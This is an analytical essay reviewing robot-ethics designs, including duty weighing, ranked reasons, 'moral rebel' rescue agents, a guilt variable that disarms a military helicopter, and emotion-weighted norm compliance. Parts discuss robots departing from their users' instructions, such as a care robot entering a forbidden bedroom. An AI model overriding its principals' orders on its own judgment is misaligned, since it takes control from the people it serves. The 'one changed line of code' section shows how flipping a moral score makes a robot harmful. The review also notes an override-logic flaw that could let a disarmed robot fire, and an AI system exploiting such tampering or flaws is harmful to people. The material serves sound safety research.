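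An order stops counting abruptly when the human's predicted safety falls below 0.75. In the safety formula, this happens about 36 centimetres from the danger, so the order still counts if the robot predicts that the human will stop at 37 centimetres, but not at 35. These distances are calculated from the formula and are not findings of the study. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the formula's numbers arbitrarily, and report that other values gave similar results. They also made the robot change course only when the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that measurement noise doesn't make it switch back and forth. The abrupt cutoff has nothing to do with emotion, but an affect variable that moves a threshold may need a similar margin.

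The predictions in these experiments were easy because the human walked in a straight line at about 3 centimetres a second, less than half the robot's speed, and always stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The care robot would have the harder task of predicting what a woman it cannot see is doing behind a closed door.

### Weighing duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, assume that a robot has several duties, none of which always overrides the others. In Scientific American, they describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication. If the patient refuses, the robot has to weigh the medicine's benefits and the harm of going without it against the patient's right to decide. At some point it notifies an overseer, such as a doctor.

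In a later version for elder care, the robot scored each possible action on seven duties, using small whole numbers. When a reminder was due, reminding the patient scored 1 for honouring commitments and every other action scored −1. Warning the patient scored −1 for respecting autonomy, and notifying an overseer scored −2. The robot therefore gave the reminder. The scores change with the situation, so an action that was too intrusive an hour ago can become the right one.

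The Andersons' program GenEth works out how the duties trade off through a dialogue with ethicists about particular cases, so a programmer doesn't have to guess. This seems better than choosing weights without considering cases, because people are often surer of their judgment about a case than of a numerical weight.

Strictly speaking, a robot that weighs its duties against each other never breaks a rule, because none of those duties is absolute. It treats the order to stay out of the bedroom as a reason to respect the woman's autonomy, and overrides it if the likely harm is serious enough. But designers still have to decide how the robot should score harm from a thud and a silence. They face the same problem with appraisal formulas.

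### Ranking reasons

A robot can rank its reasons without putting numbers on them. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) trained a simulated robot to deliver packages across a narrow bridge. People also use the bridge, and the robot can knock them into the water. Others fall in from the shore and drown unless the robot pulls them out.

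The robot starts with no moral rules. A "moral judge", which was a program here but could be a group of people, watches what it does. When the robot acts wrongly, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. The robot stores this as a new rule and ranks it above the rules it had been following. It learned not to push anyone on the bridge, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first if it cannot do both. If it hasn't learned how to rank conflicting duties, it chooses between them at random.

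The rule against pushing acts as a filter that removes risky actions while the robot carries on with its delivery. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) had already proposed this kind of filter. The duty to rescue instead switches control to a separate neural network that has learned only how to rescue people.

Somebody fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs. The robot made a rescue in all 631 and still delivered every package. Its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and each time it followed its ranking exactly and pushed a person off the bridge.

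Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no reasons, only a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes. Somebody fell in during 874 of this agent's runs, and it made a rescue each time and pushed nobody. It had learned that a drowning person would last long enough for it to wait one step while the bridge cleared. It had also learned where people would fall in, and went there in advance.

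Judged by results alone, the agent with the single reward was better. Dargasz replies that it had learned the quirks of one simulation, and that a robot in the real world would not know how long a swimmer had left. This objection has some merit, and the method for setting the agent's reward was also sensitive to where the robot started. The weight on moral conduct had to be at least 0.53 if the robot always started in the same place, but at least 3.56 if it could start anywhere. Still, a sensible person would also pause for a second to avoid knocking a bystander into a river. The ranked robot couldn't do this because its reasoning ignored probabilities.

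### Five rescuers and a promise

Designers can also combine these methods. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested what each method adds by comparing five simulated search-and-rescue agents that differed only in when they could depart from their instructions. They define moral rebellion as deviating from a user-assigned task for moral reasons.

Each scenario took place on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with five people to rescue, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and a safe haven in one corner. The user told the rescuer to save one particular person. The rescuer had to reach a person within 45 units of time to save them, and could carry two people at once. It could enter hazard zones, but doing so broke a norm. All five rescuers faced the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. The first time, each step into a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. The second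 time, hazards didn't slow the rescuer down, but entering them still broke the norm.

The researchers wanted a good rescuer to respond to its assignment, take opportunities to save other people, respect norms, and keep the commitments it has accepted. All five agents pursued the assigned rescue, so they differed only on the other three requirements.

| Agent | Saves others on the way | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned person saved, slow hazards | Assigned person saved, no slowing |
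|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic (duty-based) | no | yes | no | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.2% | 81.1% |

In the researchers' example, the user sends the rescuer to fetch John. The utilitarian agent notices Sheila and detours to collect her, and John's time runs out. The utilitarian-deontic agent also detours for Sheila and fails to reach John in time, though it takes a route that avoids the hazards. The dutiful agent calculates that it can't reach both in time, so it leaves Sheila, saves John, and then picks up a third person, Max.

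The utilitarian agent turned aside whenever picking someone up would raise this score:

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The formula penalises deaths heavily, but the agent only calculated the score up to the moment of the pick-up. Sheila added 50 points immediately, and the comparison left out John's later death. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission might have done much better, so the poor results are stronger evidence against short-sighted scoring than against utilitarian ethics.

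The dutiful agent used the same score, but also refused any detour that would make it too late for the assigned person. It could make one detour per mission. When hazards caused no delay, it saved 1.54 people on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When hazards did cause delays, it saved more people than any other agent. Keeping its commitment therefore did not reduce the number of people saved overall.

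Respecting the norm had a more mixed effect. When hazards were slow, the deontic agent saved its assigned person more often than the amoral one, because going around the hazards saved time. Once hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent saved its person every time, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed in about 19 per cent of scenarios. Hazards could cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, so most of these failures probably involved people lying inside a hazard zone. (This is an inference from the set-up, not a result that the study reports.)

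If so, the dutiful agent had the bedroom-door problem too. It could depart from its instructions but not from its norm, and it left people behind while fully complying with that norm. The agents also depended on rules written for this one task, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say other tasks would need their own rules.

None of the five had an affect variable, so the study can't show whether one would help. But it does set a demanding standard for adding one. A simple check on whether the robot could still arrive in time was enough to stop it from abandoning the person it had promised to save, where a designer might have used guilt or loyalty.

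### One changed line of code

The robots so far did harm because their rules or calculations fell short, but somebody could also make them harmful on purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how hard this would be. They again used two NAO robots, with one playing the human. The human had to walk to one of two positions without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and it could do nothing, go to either position itself, or point to either one.

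For each option, the robot predicted how good the outcome would be for the human (*q*_human) and for itself (*q*_robot). One line of code turned these into the score that it tried to maximise:

- Ethical robot: *q* = *q*_human
- Competitive robot: *q* = *q*_robot
- Aggressive robot: *q* = −*q*_human

The ethical robot waved its arms and pointed to the correct position whenever the human set off for the wrong one. The competitive robot went straight to the correct position itself, sometimes blocking the human's way. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong position when the human was about to get it right and did nothing when the human was about to get it wrong, though it gained nothing by this.

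Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone both require predicting what is good for them. They still conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The tampering could come from a dishonest manufacturer, a user or engineer who chooses the wrong settings, or a hacker. Encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server would help, but would probably not deter a determined attacker.

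Part of this danger would remain without any explicit ethics, because a robot that can predict what people want can be useful to a criminal even if it has no moral score. But the score makes misuse easier, because it already marks which outcomes are good for people and the criminal only has to reverse its sign.

Any moral score that a robot tries to maximise can be reversed, whether or not it is named after an emotion, so replacing compassion with a weight gives no protection. If someone changed the sign in front of "dead" in the rescuers' formula, the utilitarian agent would gain points for deaths. Reversing a ranking of reasons or the weight on a duty would be just as easy.

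It matters more whether the score is used to choose actions or only to block them. If an attacker reversed the governor's test for prohibitions, the governor would let forbidden attacks through but still couldn't devise an attack of its own. The aggressive robot used its score to choose actions, so it looked for the most harmful one. This is a reason to keep moral numbers of every kind in a component that can only block actions, at least on dangerous machines. The drawback, again, is that such a component will never send the care robot through the door.

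### Where these designs hold up, and where they break

People can usually find out why one of these machines acted as it did. The governor reports which constraint stopped an attack, and Dargasz could display the reason the delivery robot was following at any moment. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) develops this further by separating moral decisions from the AI that pursues the task. One module works out what is morally permitted, and a guard enforces the result. The paper's main example is a therapy assistant built on a language model, which must keep a patient's confidences but may have to act if the patient is at risk of self-harm. An overseer who disagrees with a decision can point to the reason behind it and supply a better one.

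Separate constraints are also easier to check because engineers can test or formally verify an ethical layer without understanding the rest of the robot. The deontic rescuer and the two built on it never entered a hazard zone in their scenarios.

A machine can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are incomplete. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about 25 cases of queue-jumping at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, and analysed the answers of 301 participants. They suggest that a customer who has dropped a spoon can probably get a new one without queueing again, and that one who just wants a glass of tap water can usually skip the queue too. One who wants a soda probably can't, even if it would cause no more delay than the water. Awad and colleagues argue that learned rules can fail on exceptions just as written ones can,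 because an exception may look very different from anything in the training examples.

They also point to a way of finding exceptions that needs neither a list nor an emotion. People sometimes accept a breach because the person the rule protects would agree to it. In the bedroom example, the woman told the robot to stay out, but if she were unconscious she would almost certainly want it to come in. A robot that could judge this reliably would need no compassion variable to justify entering, but no one has yet built one that can.

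Conflicts between rules cause trouble even when the list of rules is complete. Dargasz tested the delivery robot in 1,000 runs that all began with its two duties in conflict, and gave anyone in the water a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The robot pushed people off the bridge 450 times and scored only 413 for rescues. It still ranked rescue first, although its rescue attempts now usually failed. Dargasz accepts that such figures may turn people against the ranking, and that a robot should in principle be able to take likely outcomes into account.

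Finally, a machine can have the right rule and still misjudge the situation. In another test, Dargasz trained the delivery robot on a map with two bridges, where a person always stood on the left one, and then moved the person to the right one. Over 1,000 runs, the robot pushed people off 438 times and never detected a conflict between its duties. It still had its rule against pushing, but the network that estimated the risk had learned to recognise danger only on the left. The agent with the single reward also pushed people off 195 times and made only 477 deliveries. After Dargasz retrained the risk network, the delivery robot pushed no one but reached its destination in only 586 runs. Retraining its route-finding as well raised that number. A compassion variable calculated from the same faulty estimate of risk would not have protected the person on the right bridge.

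## What did a robot with a guilt variable do?

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented a prototype for a military robot. The adaptor uses a guilt variable to make the robot more restrained after it misjudges a risk and hurts someone. The variable can take weapons away from the robot but can never give it new ones.

### From a questionnaire to a helicopter

Arkin and colleagues based the variable on a model of human guilt that the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. The model gives the probability *P* that a person will feel guilty in a particular situation:

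logit(*P*) = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

*β* is the situation's power to make people feel guilty, *θ* is the person's threshold for guilt, and *a* sets how strongly *P*, the probability that the person feels guilty, depends on the difference between them. The logit of *P* is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), which is zero when *P* is 50 per cent. Someone whose threshold equals the situation's power therefore has a 50 per cent chance of feeling guilty.

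Smits and De Boeck fitted the model to the answers of 268 school students aged 17 to 19. The students read ten short stories and imagined themselves in each one. In one story they copied another person's homework, and in another somebody stole a jacket they had borrowed. They said whether they would feel they had violated a moral or personal code, whether they would worry about it, whether they would want to make amends, and whether they would feel guilty. A weighted sum of the first three reactions closely reproduced each story's power to cause guilt:

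*β* = 0.245 × norm violation + 0.591 × worry + 0.300 × wish to make amends − 0.082

The stolen jacket scored 0.82 and the copied homework −0.82. A student with a threshold of zero would have about a 69 per cent chance of feeling guilty about the jacket and an 8 per cent chance of feeling guilty about the homework. (These percentages are arithmetic from the published estimates, with *a* at 1 for the jacket and 3 for the homework.)

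Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side of the equation and replaced the probability with an amount:

Guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

The symbols stayed the same, but most of their meanings changed.

| Part of the model | For the students | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Result | chance that a person feels guilty | guilt to add after an attack |
| Components of *β* | norm violation, worry, wish to make amends | four kinds of harm |
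| Weights of the components | estimated from answers | chosen arbitrarily by the designer |
| Constant added to *β* | estimated from answers | derived from the operator's input |
| *a* | how sharply the answer depends on *β* − *θ* | how important the mission is |
| *θ* | the person's sensitivity to guilt | a value set for each robot before the mission |

The students' answers therefore provide no evidence for the robot's numbers. Worry had the largest weight in the questionnaire, but nothing in the robot corresponds to it or to the wish to make amends. The idea of a weighted sum and a threshold carried over to the robot, but an engineer could easily have thought of that without a theory of guilt.

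### When the number rises

Operators and other friendly personnel can raise the robot's guilt by criticising what it has done. The robot can also find fault with itself. After each attack it estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence, and compares this with the prediction it made before firing. For each type of damage, it checks whether

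actual damage − predicted damage > *t*

where *t* is the error that the designer will tolerate. If *t* is zero for civilian casualties, one unexpected casualty is enough.

This test measures unexpected harm, so if the robot predicts two civilian deaths and two civilians die, it adds no guilt. Arkin and colleagues intend guilt to follow only from unintentional effects, and leave foreseen harm to the governor. Many people, however, would feel guilty about a death they had foreseen, perhaps more than about an accidental one.

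Once the robot has found an unexpected harm, it calculates how much guilt to add from four components.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military importance allows | 25 |

For casualties themselves, the robot multiplies the weight by the number of people. For excess harms, it multiplies 50 or 25 by the size of its misjudgement, where a small underestimate counts as 1. It then multiplies the sum by *a*, which is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The same deaths therefore produce half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

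The robot adds the result to a running total of guilt, which never falls during the mission unless an operator overrides it. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. When guilt passes a threshold, the robot can't use that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches a maximum set by the designer or commander, the robot can't use any weapons. It can stay in the field, but only for work such as reconnaissance.

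### Two attacks

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In their scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it has permission to attack. It carries precision-guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each treated as a separate weapon class. The mission has medium necessity, and the maximum guilt is 100.

In the first zone, the helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the attack killed two civilians, and the robot sees that the blast badly damaged a nearby building. Both misjudgements count as 1:

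Guilt = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The calculation takes zero friendly casualties at infinite weight to be zero, and includes neither *θ* nor any operator input.

The total is now above the threshold for bombs, so the robot loses them and continues its patrol. In the second zone it has to use missiles, and it again causes civilian casualties that it hadn't predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the robot loses its missiles and gun too. It stays disarmed until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after the robot returns.

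Of the 57.75 points, 37.5 come from underestimating the harm to civilians, 18.75 from the building, and only 1.5 from the number of deaths. Each further death would add 0.75, as long as the underestimate still counted as 1.

In the second zone, the robot needed another 42.25 points to reach 100. If its civilian estimate was again wrong by one level and no building suffered, six deaths would have taken the total to 99.75 and seven to 100.5. After six deaths, it would not yet have reached the point of complete disarmament. (This breakdown is arithmetic from the published formula and weights, and Arkin and colleagues don't report a figure for the second attack.)

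Arkin and colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders and the work only a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to treat the weights as anyone's view of what a life is worth. They suggest that designers could set many of the parameters through simulation, or with a learning method that nobody had yet developed. But somebody would have to choose real values before using such a robot, and the example shows how easily a plausible-looking table can make a building count for more than two people.

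The scenario also has no comparison run with the adaptor switched off. It shows that the robot lost its weapons as programmed, but it doesn't show that fewer civilians would die.

### The case for a variable that can only restrict

If a designer gets the weights wrong, a variable that can only restrict limits the damage. Suppose that *W*(*g*) is the set of weapons available to the robot when its guilt is *g*. Without an override, the following always holds:

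if *g*₂ > *g*₁, then *W*(*g*₂) ⊆ *W*(*g*₁)

In words, more guilt never makes another weapon available. The notation is new here, but the property follows from the published design. An engineer can check it in the code without knowing whether 50 is a sensible weight for excess casualties. If the weight is too high, the robot disarms too soon, and if it is too low, the robot behaves much as it would without the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues make a similar argument when they describe the system as "monotonically less destructive" when outcomes are uncertain or inaccurate.

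This is an advantage over an emotion that can grant permission, because a wrong weight in such an emotion could cause an attack that the rules would have prevented. But the guarantee covers only the robot's weapons, and having fewer weapons doesn't always reduce harm.

Once the robot has lost its bombs, the governor searches the remaining weapons for the best option. For some targets, a precision-guided bomb may endanger the fewest civilians, so without it the robot must either hold its fire or use a weapon that endangers more of them. The governor should reject any attack that it predicts will be disproportionate, but in the scenario its predictions were faulty. The adaptor removed the bombs without correcting the method of prediction, and civilians died in the second zone as well.

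Disarming the robot can also lead to deaths. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) accept in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that an autonomous system might defend soldiers under attack. Under the published weights, a robot that accidentally hit one friendly soldier would reach maximum guilt at once and could no longer protect the rest of the unit. On most missions, disarming it may still be the right choice, since a robot that has just shot its own side has shown that it is dangerous.

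### Who can lift the restriction?

An operator who overrides the adaptor must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. Arkin and colleagues designed the override procedure for the robot's ethical limits in general. To let the robot fire when its rules forbid it, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must send separate coded authorisations. The operator first sees an explanation of each constraint the attack might violate and must acknowledge the constraints one by one. The system then notifies higher authorities. One person can stop an attack without giving an explanation.

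This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken stop is usually easier to put right than a mistaken attack. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can "only err on the side of not firing". While that override exists, guilt restricts the robot but not the people commanding it. The video of the helicopter scenario shows an operator starting an override.

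The published logic also has a weakness. The robot combines its own permission with the operator's override using an "exclusive or", so it can fire when exactly one of the two is on.

| Robot's own permission | Operator's override | Can it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Off | No |
| No | On | Yes |
| Yes | Off | Yes |
| Yes | On | No |

Suppose an operator turns on the override to stop an attack that the robot's rules allow, and leaves it on. A report of civilian deaths from an earlier attack then raises the guilt variable to its maximum, which changes the robot's own permission from yes to no. According to the table, the robot can now fire, even though the override and the guilt variable were each meant to prevent that.

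Arkin and colleagues report no such failure. Repeating the two-person check in software whenever the robot's permission changed would prevent it, as would separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack. But a programmer who implemented the table literally could break the guarantee that guilt only restricts the robot, even without changing the guilt formula.

### Too late and too crude?

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) criticises the plans for guilt in one of Arkin's earlier reports. One objection is that guilt works only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. Arkin answered that the robot could learn to avoid similar situations, but LaGrandeur points out that few battlefield situations are identical and asks how many atrocities a robot would need to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

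The adaptor partly solves this problem because it works even when the next situation differs from the last one. A robot that has lost its bombs cannot bomb anybody, so the adaptor can prevent a second disaster without identifying what caused the first. But the first two civilians still die, and only better predictions or stricter rules could have saved them. Arkin's later work has given more attention to what happens before a weapon is deployed. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for assessing a weapon's legal and ethical readiness, with the aim of reducing harm to civilians.

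LaGrandeur's doubts about learning remain unanswered because Arkin and Ulam hadn't built the learning component, which Arkin and colleagues say "remains to be implemented". In their design, a review after the mission could turn the causes of the robot's guilt into new prohibitions. After the helicopter's mission, for example, the review might add a rule against bombing within a certain distance of an occupied building. The robot would change its rules only between missions, and the operator would see every change before sending the robot out again. This would make the learning easier to oversee, but the robot would learn nothing between the first zone and the second.

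LaGrandeur also objects to reducing guilt to a true-or-false variable, because people feel guilt in degrees. This objection doesn't apply to the adaptor, whose guilt can take many values between zero and its maximum. Arkin and colleagues state that guilt comes in variable amounts. Five years before LaGrandeur wrote, Briggs (2010) had publicly explained the formula in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides for a university course.

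The objection still partly applies to how the robot uses its guilt value. Each class of weapon is either available or not, so the helicopter has at most four states: fully armed, without bombs, without bombs and missiles, and disarmed. A rise in guilt changes the robot's behavior only when it crosses a threshold. A person who felt guiltier after a second mistake might check the target again or ask a colleague for advice. In the published design, the adaptor responds to rising guilt by withdrawing weapons. It could instead require more certainty before firing, which would still only restrict the robot.

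### Guilt or penalty points?

Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable works like the penalty points that many countries give drivers for offences. The points add up, with more for serious offences, and a driver who reaches the limit loses their licence for a time. Nobody calls this guilt, and the helicopter would have lost the same weapons at the same moments if Arkin and Ulam had named their variable "penalty points".

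The word "guilt" might still be useful if it had led the designers to include something a plain counter would lack, such as a link to a particular act. Arkin and colleagues distinguish guilt, which condemns something one has done, from shame, which condemns oneself. But the adaptor adds all its guilt together and withdraws weapons in order of their destructive power, regardless of which weapon caused the harm. If the chain gun had killed the two civilians, and the prediction had been wrong by the same amount, the robot would have lost its bombs and kept the gun. The designers use the definition of guilt, but restricting the whole robot, whatever it did wrong, seems closer to shame.

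Guilt might also prompt repair. Arkin and colleagues cite a psychological model in which guilty people withdraw from the person they have wronged until they get a chance to make amends, and then seek contact again. The students in the questionnaire also connected guilt with making amends. The adaptor includes the withdrawal but not the repair. The helicopter doesn't call for medical help or mark the damaged building for rescuers, and nothing it could do during the mission would reduce its guilt. Ruling out reductions prevents the robot from regaining its weapons through a token gesture. However, a designer could have made guilt prompt the robot to help the victims while still never letting its guilt value fall.

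The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" as the internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after a mistake, so that it doesn't repeat it. A counter alone doesn't meet this definition. The working part of the adaptor isn't machine guilt, because it switches off weapons but leaves the robot's representations unchanged. The missing review after the mission would have come much closer to meeting the definition.

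Human guilt also affects other people. *Guilt*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, argues that guilt is more credible when people show it through behaviour that a cheat wouldn't want to fake. In its example, a lawyer restores his reputation by whipping himself in public after each swindle, because a rival who cared less about the money wouldn't whip himself just to pretend. A counter hidden in a robot's memory sends no such signal. Losing weapons is visible, but the loss falls on the army that owns the robot, and its commanders can ask for an override.

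Arkin and colleagues' explanation for leaving out a compassion variable weakens the case for calling another variable "guilt". They say that psychology offered few models of compassion to copy, but that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By the same reasoning, a designer could express guilt as a rule that the robot stops using bombs after an unexpected civilian death. For three weapons and a handful of harms, a short list of such rules would be easier for a commander to learn than a weighted sum. The sum is more useful when many small harms need to add up to a large consequence, but penalty points can do that too.

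The name "guilt" may affect people more than it affects the robot. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports a survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and members of the public. Of these respondents, 49 per cent thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59 per cent thought sympathy would be, and 75 per cent opposed anger. The survey shows which emotions people would like a robot to have, but it doesn't support a particular formula. Someone who approves of a robot with guilt may imagine one that understands what it has done, while the helicopter only stores a value of 57.75 points.

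Arkin has since considered a wider role for moral emotions. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) describe a project on how robots can reconcile ethical frameworks that recommend different actions. An emotion that helps to choose between frameworks could lead a robot to take an action it would otherwise not have taken. A designer could then no longer guarantee that a wrong weight would only make the robot more cautious.

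## What happens when emotion moves the threshold for obeying?

The guilt variable in Arkin's helicopter can only take weapons away. Other designers let an emotion count either for or against obeying, so it can also lead an agent to break a rule. A care robot needs something like this if compassion is ever to make it break a rule against opening a closed door. But this design gives up Arkin's guarantee that guilt can only restrict the agent further.

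### Shame, fear and hope on a wet road

In *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) designed a software assistant that plans a driver's route and speed on each stretch. In their example, the law requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain or pay a fine. The assistant decides whether to obey, and should decide as its user would.

It calculates its willingness to comply as a weighted average:

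willingness = (*w*₁ × self-interest + *w*₂ × expectations + *w*₃ × emotions) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

Self-interest measures how much the driver wants what the norm requires, and expectations cover fines and rewards. All three scores run from −1 to 1. The assistant obeys the norm if willingness is above 0.1 and deliberately breaks it if willingness is below −0.1. In between, it ignores the norm and does what it would have done anyway.

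The emotion score has two parts. Shame runs from 0 to 1 and can only favour obeying. Fear runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the assistant predicts will happen if it breaks the norm:

fear = −Σ(*p*ⱼ × *d*ⱼ) / Σ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of a consequence and *d*ⱼ is how desirable it is. When the consequences are mostly good, the result is negative. Criado and colleagues call a negative result hope, and it favours breaking the norm. The assistant adds shame and fear, and if fear is positive it also subtracts their product, which keeps the total at or below 1.

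In their example, the driver has a fast new car and wants to show it off in a crowded area, so self-interest is −0.9. Fines there are low, which gives expectations of 0.25. The norm has the highest importance, so shame is 1. Not slowing down has a 25 per cent chance of causing an accident, which the driver wants to avoid as much as possible, so fear is also 1. The emotion score is therefore 1, and willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or about 0.12. This is just high enough for the assistant to decide to slow down.

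Without the emotion score, the average of the other two would be −0.325, and the assistant would deliberately break the norm. (Criado and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from the numbers in their example.) Emotion therefore changes the assistant's decision, but it may not change whether the car slows down. When the assistant decides to obey, it gives itself a desire to slow down with a strength of 0.29, but it already holds the driver's desire not to slow down, with a strength of 0.9. Criado and colleagues leave such conflicts to a separate process that revises the agent's desires, so the assistant might still speed.

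### How much of this is emotion?

Criado and colleagues' assistant sets shame equal to the importance society gives the norm, so an ordinary norm weight would have the same effect. They say they aren't trying to build emotional agents, and the assistant keeps no lasting emotional state. It predicts what its user would feel and uses the prediction once.

If the assistant foresees only one consequence, its probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fear formula and cancels out. The driver's fear would still be 1 even if the chance of an accident were one in a million.

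The choice of formula for fear can change the decision. Suppose the norm had an importance of 0.5 instead of 1. The published formula would still give an emotion score of 1, and the assistant would slow down. If fear were instead probability times undesirability, as in the formula that best fitted the Battleship players, fear would be 0.25 and the emotion score would be 0.625. Willingness would then be just below zero, and the assistant would ignore the norm.

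The care robot would have the same trouble with hope. Suppose it decides by its emotion score alone, and that, in invented figures, the woman's order to stay out has an importance of 0.6 and a rescue has a desirability of 0.9. The robot knows that going in might lead to a rescue, so its hope is 0.9 however unlikely an injury is. Its score is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and it goes in at the slightest noise.

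A designer might then add a second belief, that going in will upset the woman if she is unhurt, with a desirability of −0.5. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1 and no longer cancel. The robot now goes in only if it puts the chance of injury above about 86 per cent, so it stays outside at 60 per cent, its estimate after the thud and the silence. This design is brittle because adding one true and fairly obvious belief turns a robot that always enters into one that would leave a probably injured woman on the floor.

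Criado and colleagues tested their formula in simulation, comparing seven kinds of agent that weighed different combinations of the three scores. In 1,000 runs of the rain example, an assistant that considered only self-interest never decided to slow down. One that considered only emotions nearly always decided to slow down, and never decided to break the norm. In another 1,000 runs with random norms and goals, the purely emotional agents obeyed more often than those that considered only self-interest or only fines and rewards. Criado and colleagues advise against using purely emotional agents where every norm is important, because these agents would follow almost all norms.

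These results mostly follow from the formula, since shame can only push towards obeying. The rain runs also couldn't test hope, because the only consequence of speeding the assistants knew about was an accident. Criado and colleagues planned to check the model against people's own preferences but don't report doing so.

### Stealing a chocolate

Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, let predicted emotions choose between whole plans. In their example, Max wants a chocolate, and he can either steal Mary's or ask her for it. Before acting, he predicts four emotions for each plan:

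plan score = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Joy comes from reaching a personal goal, and distress from making another goal unreachable. Pride comes from restoring a moral value that is under threat, and self-reproach from threatening one. The model calculates each emotion in the same way:

emotion = chance of success × importance / cost of the plan

For pride and self-reproach, importance is how much the agent cares about the value plus how widely society shares it.

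Suppose the chocolate has an importance of 0.8, honesty has a total of 0.7, and both plans have a cost of 1. If stealing would succeed nine times in ten, it scores 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.09. If Mary would say yes three times in ten, asking scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so Max asks. If he wanted the chocolate more, at 1.1, stealing would score 0.36 and asking 0.33, so he would steal. Battaglino and colleagues intend this, because they want believable characters for stories and virtual companions. They state that they aren't modelling ideal moral deliberation.

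Pride is the more interesting emotion for a care robot because it would give the robot a reason to break the rule even if it gained nothing for itself. Going into the bedroom would threaten the woman's privacy, which produces self-reproach, but it might also restore her safety, which produces pride.

The formula goes wrong when every plan is bad. All four emotions contain the same chance of success and the same cost, so the whole score simplifies to:

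plan score = (chance of success / cost) × (importance of what the plan achieves − importance of what it threatens)

If the bracket on the right is negative, a higher cost raises the score by bringing it closer to zero. For example, if two plans are certain to succeed and each threatens 0.5 more than it achieves, the one with a cost of 1 scores −0.5 and the one with a cost of 5 scores −0.1. The published procedure picks the plan with the highest score even if all the scores are negative, so the agent would choose to do the same wrong with five times the effort. It would also prefer a plan that was less likely to work, even though a theft is still dishonest if it fails.

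After acting, the agent recalculates its emotions, but multiplies by effort instead of dividing. It would therefore predict little self-reproach for a laborious theft but register a lot afterwards. (This is an inference from the published formulas.) Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model and planned to test its equations. A simple test with two bad plans would probably have exposed the problem.

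### Moods and role models

Both of these designs predict emotions for the choice at hand, so an inspector with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. A mood makes this harder because it depends on what happened earlier. In *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (2022), an agent can violate a norm because its current mood promotes doing so, and the violation can then cause guilt or shame. A care robot built this way might obey an order in the morning and disobey it at night, and a carer would need a record of the whole day to see why.

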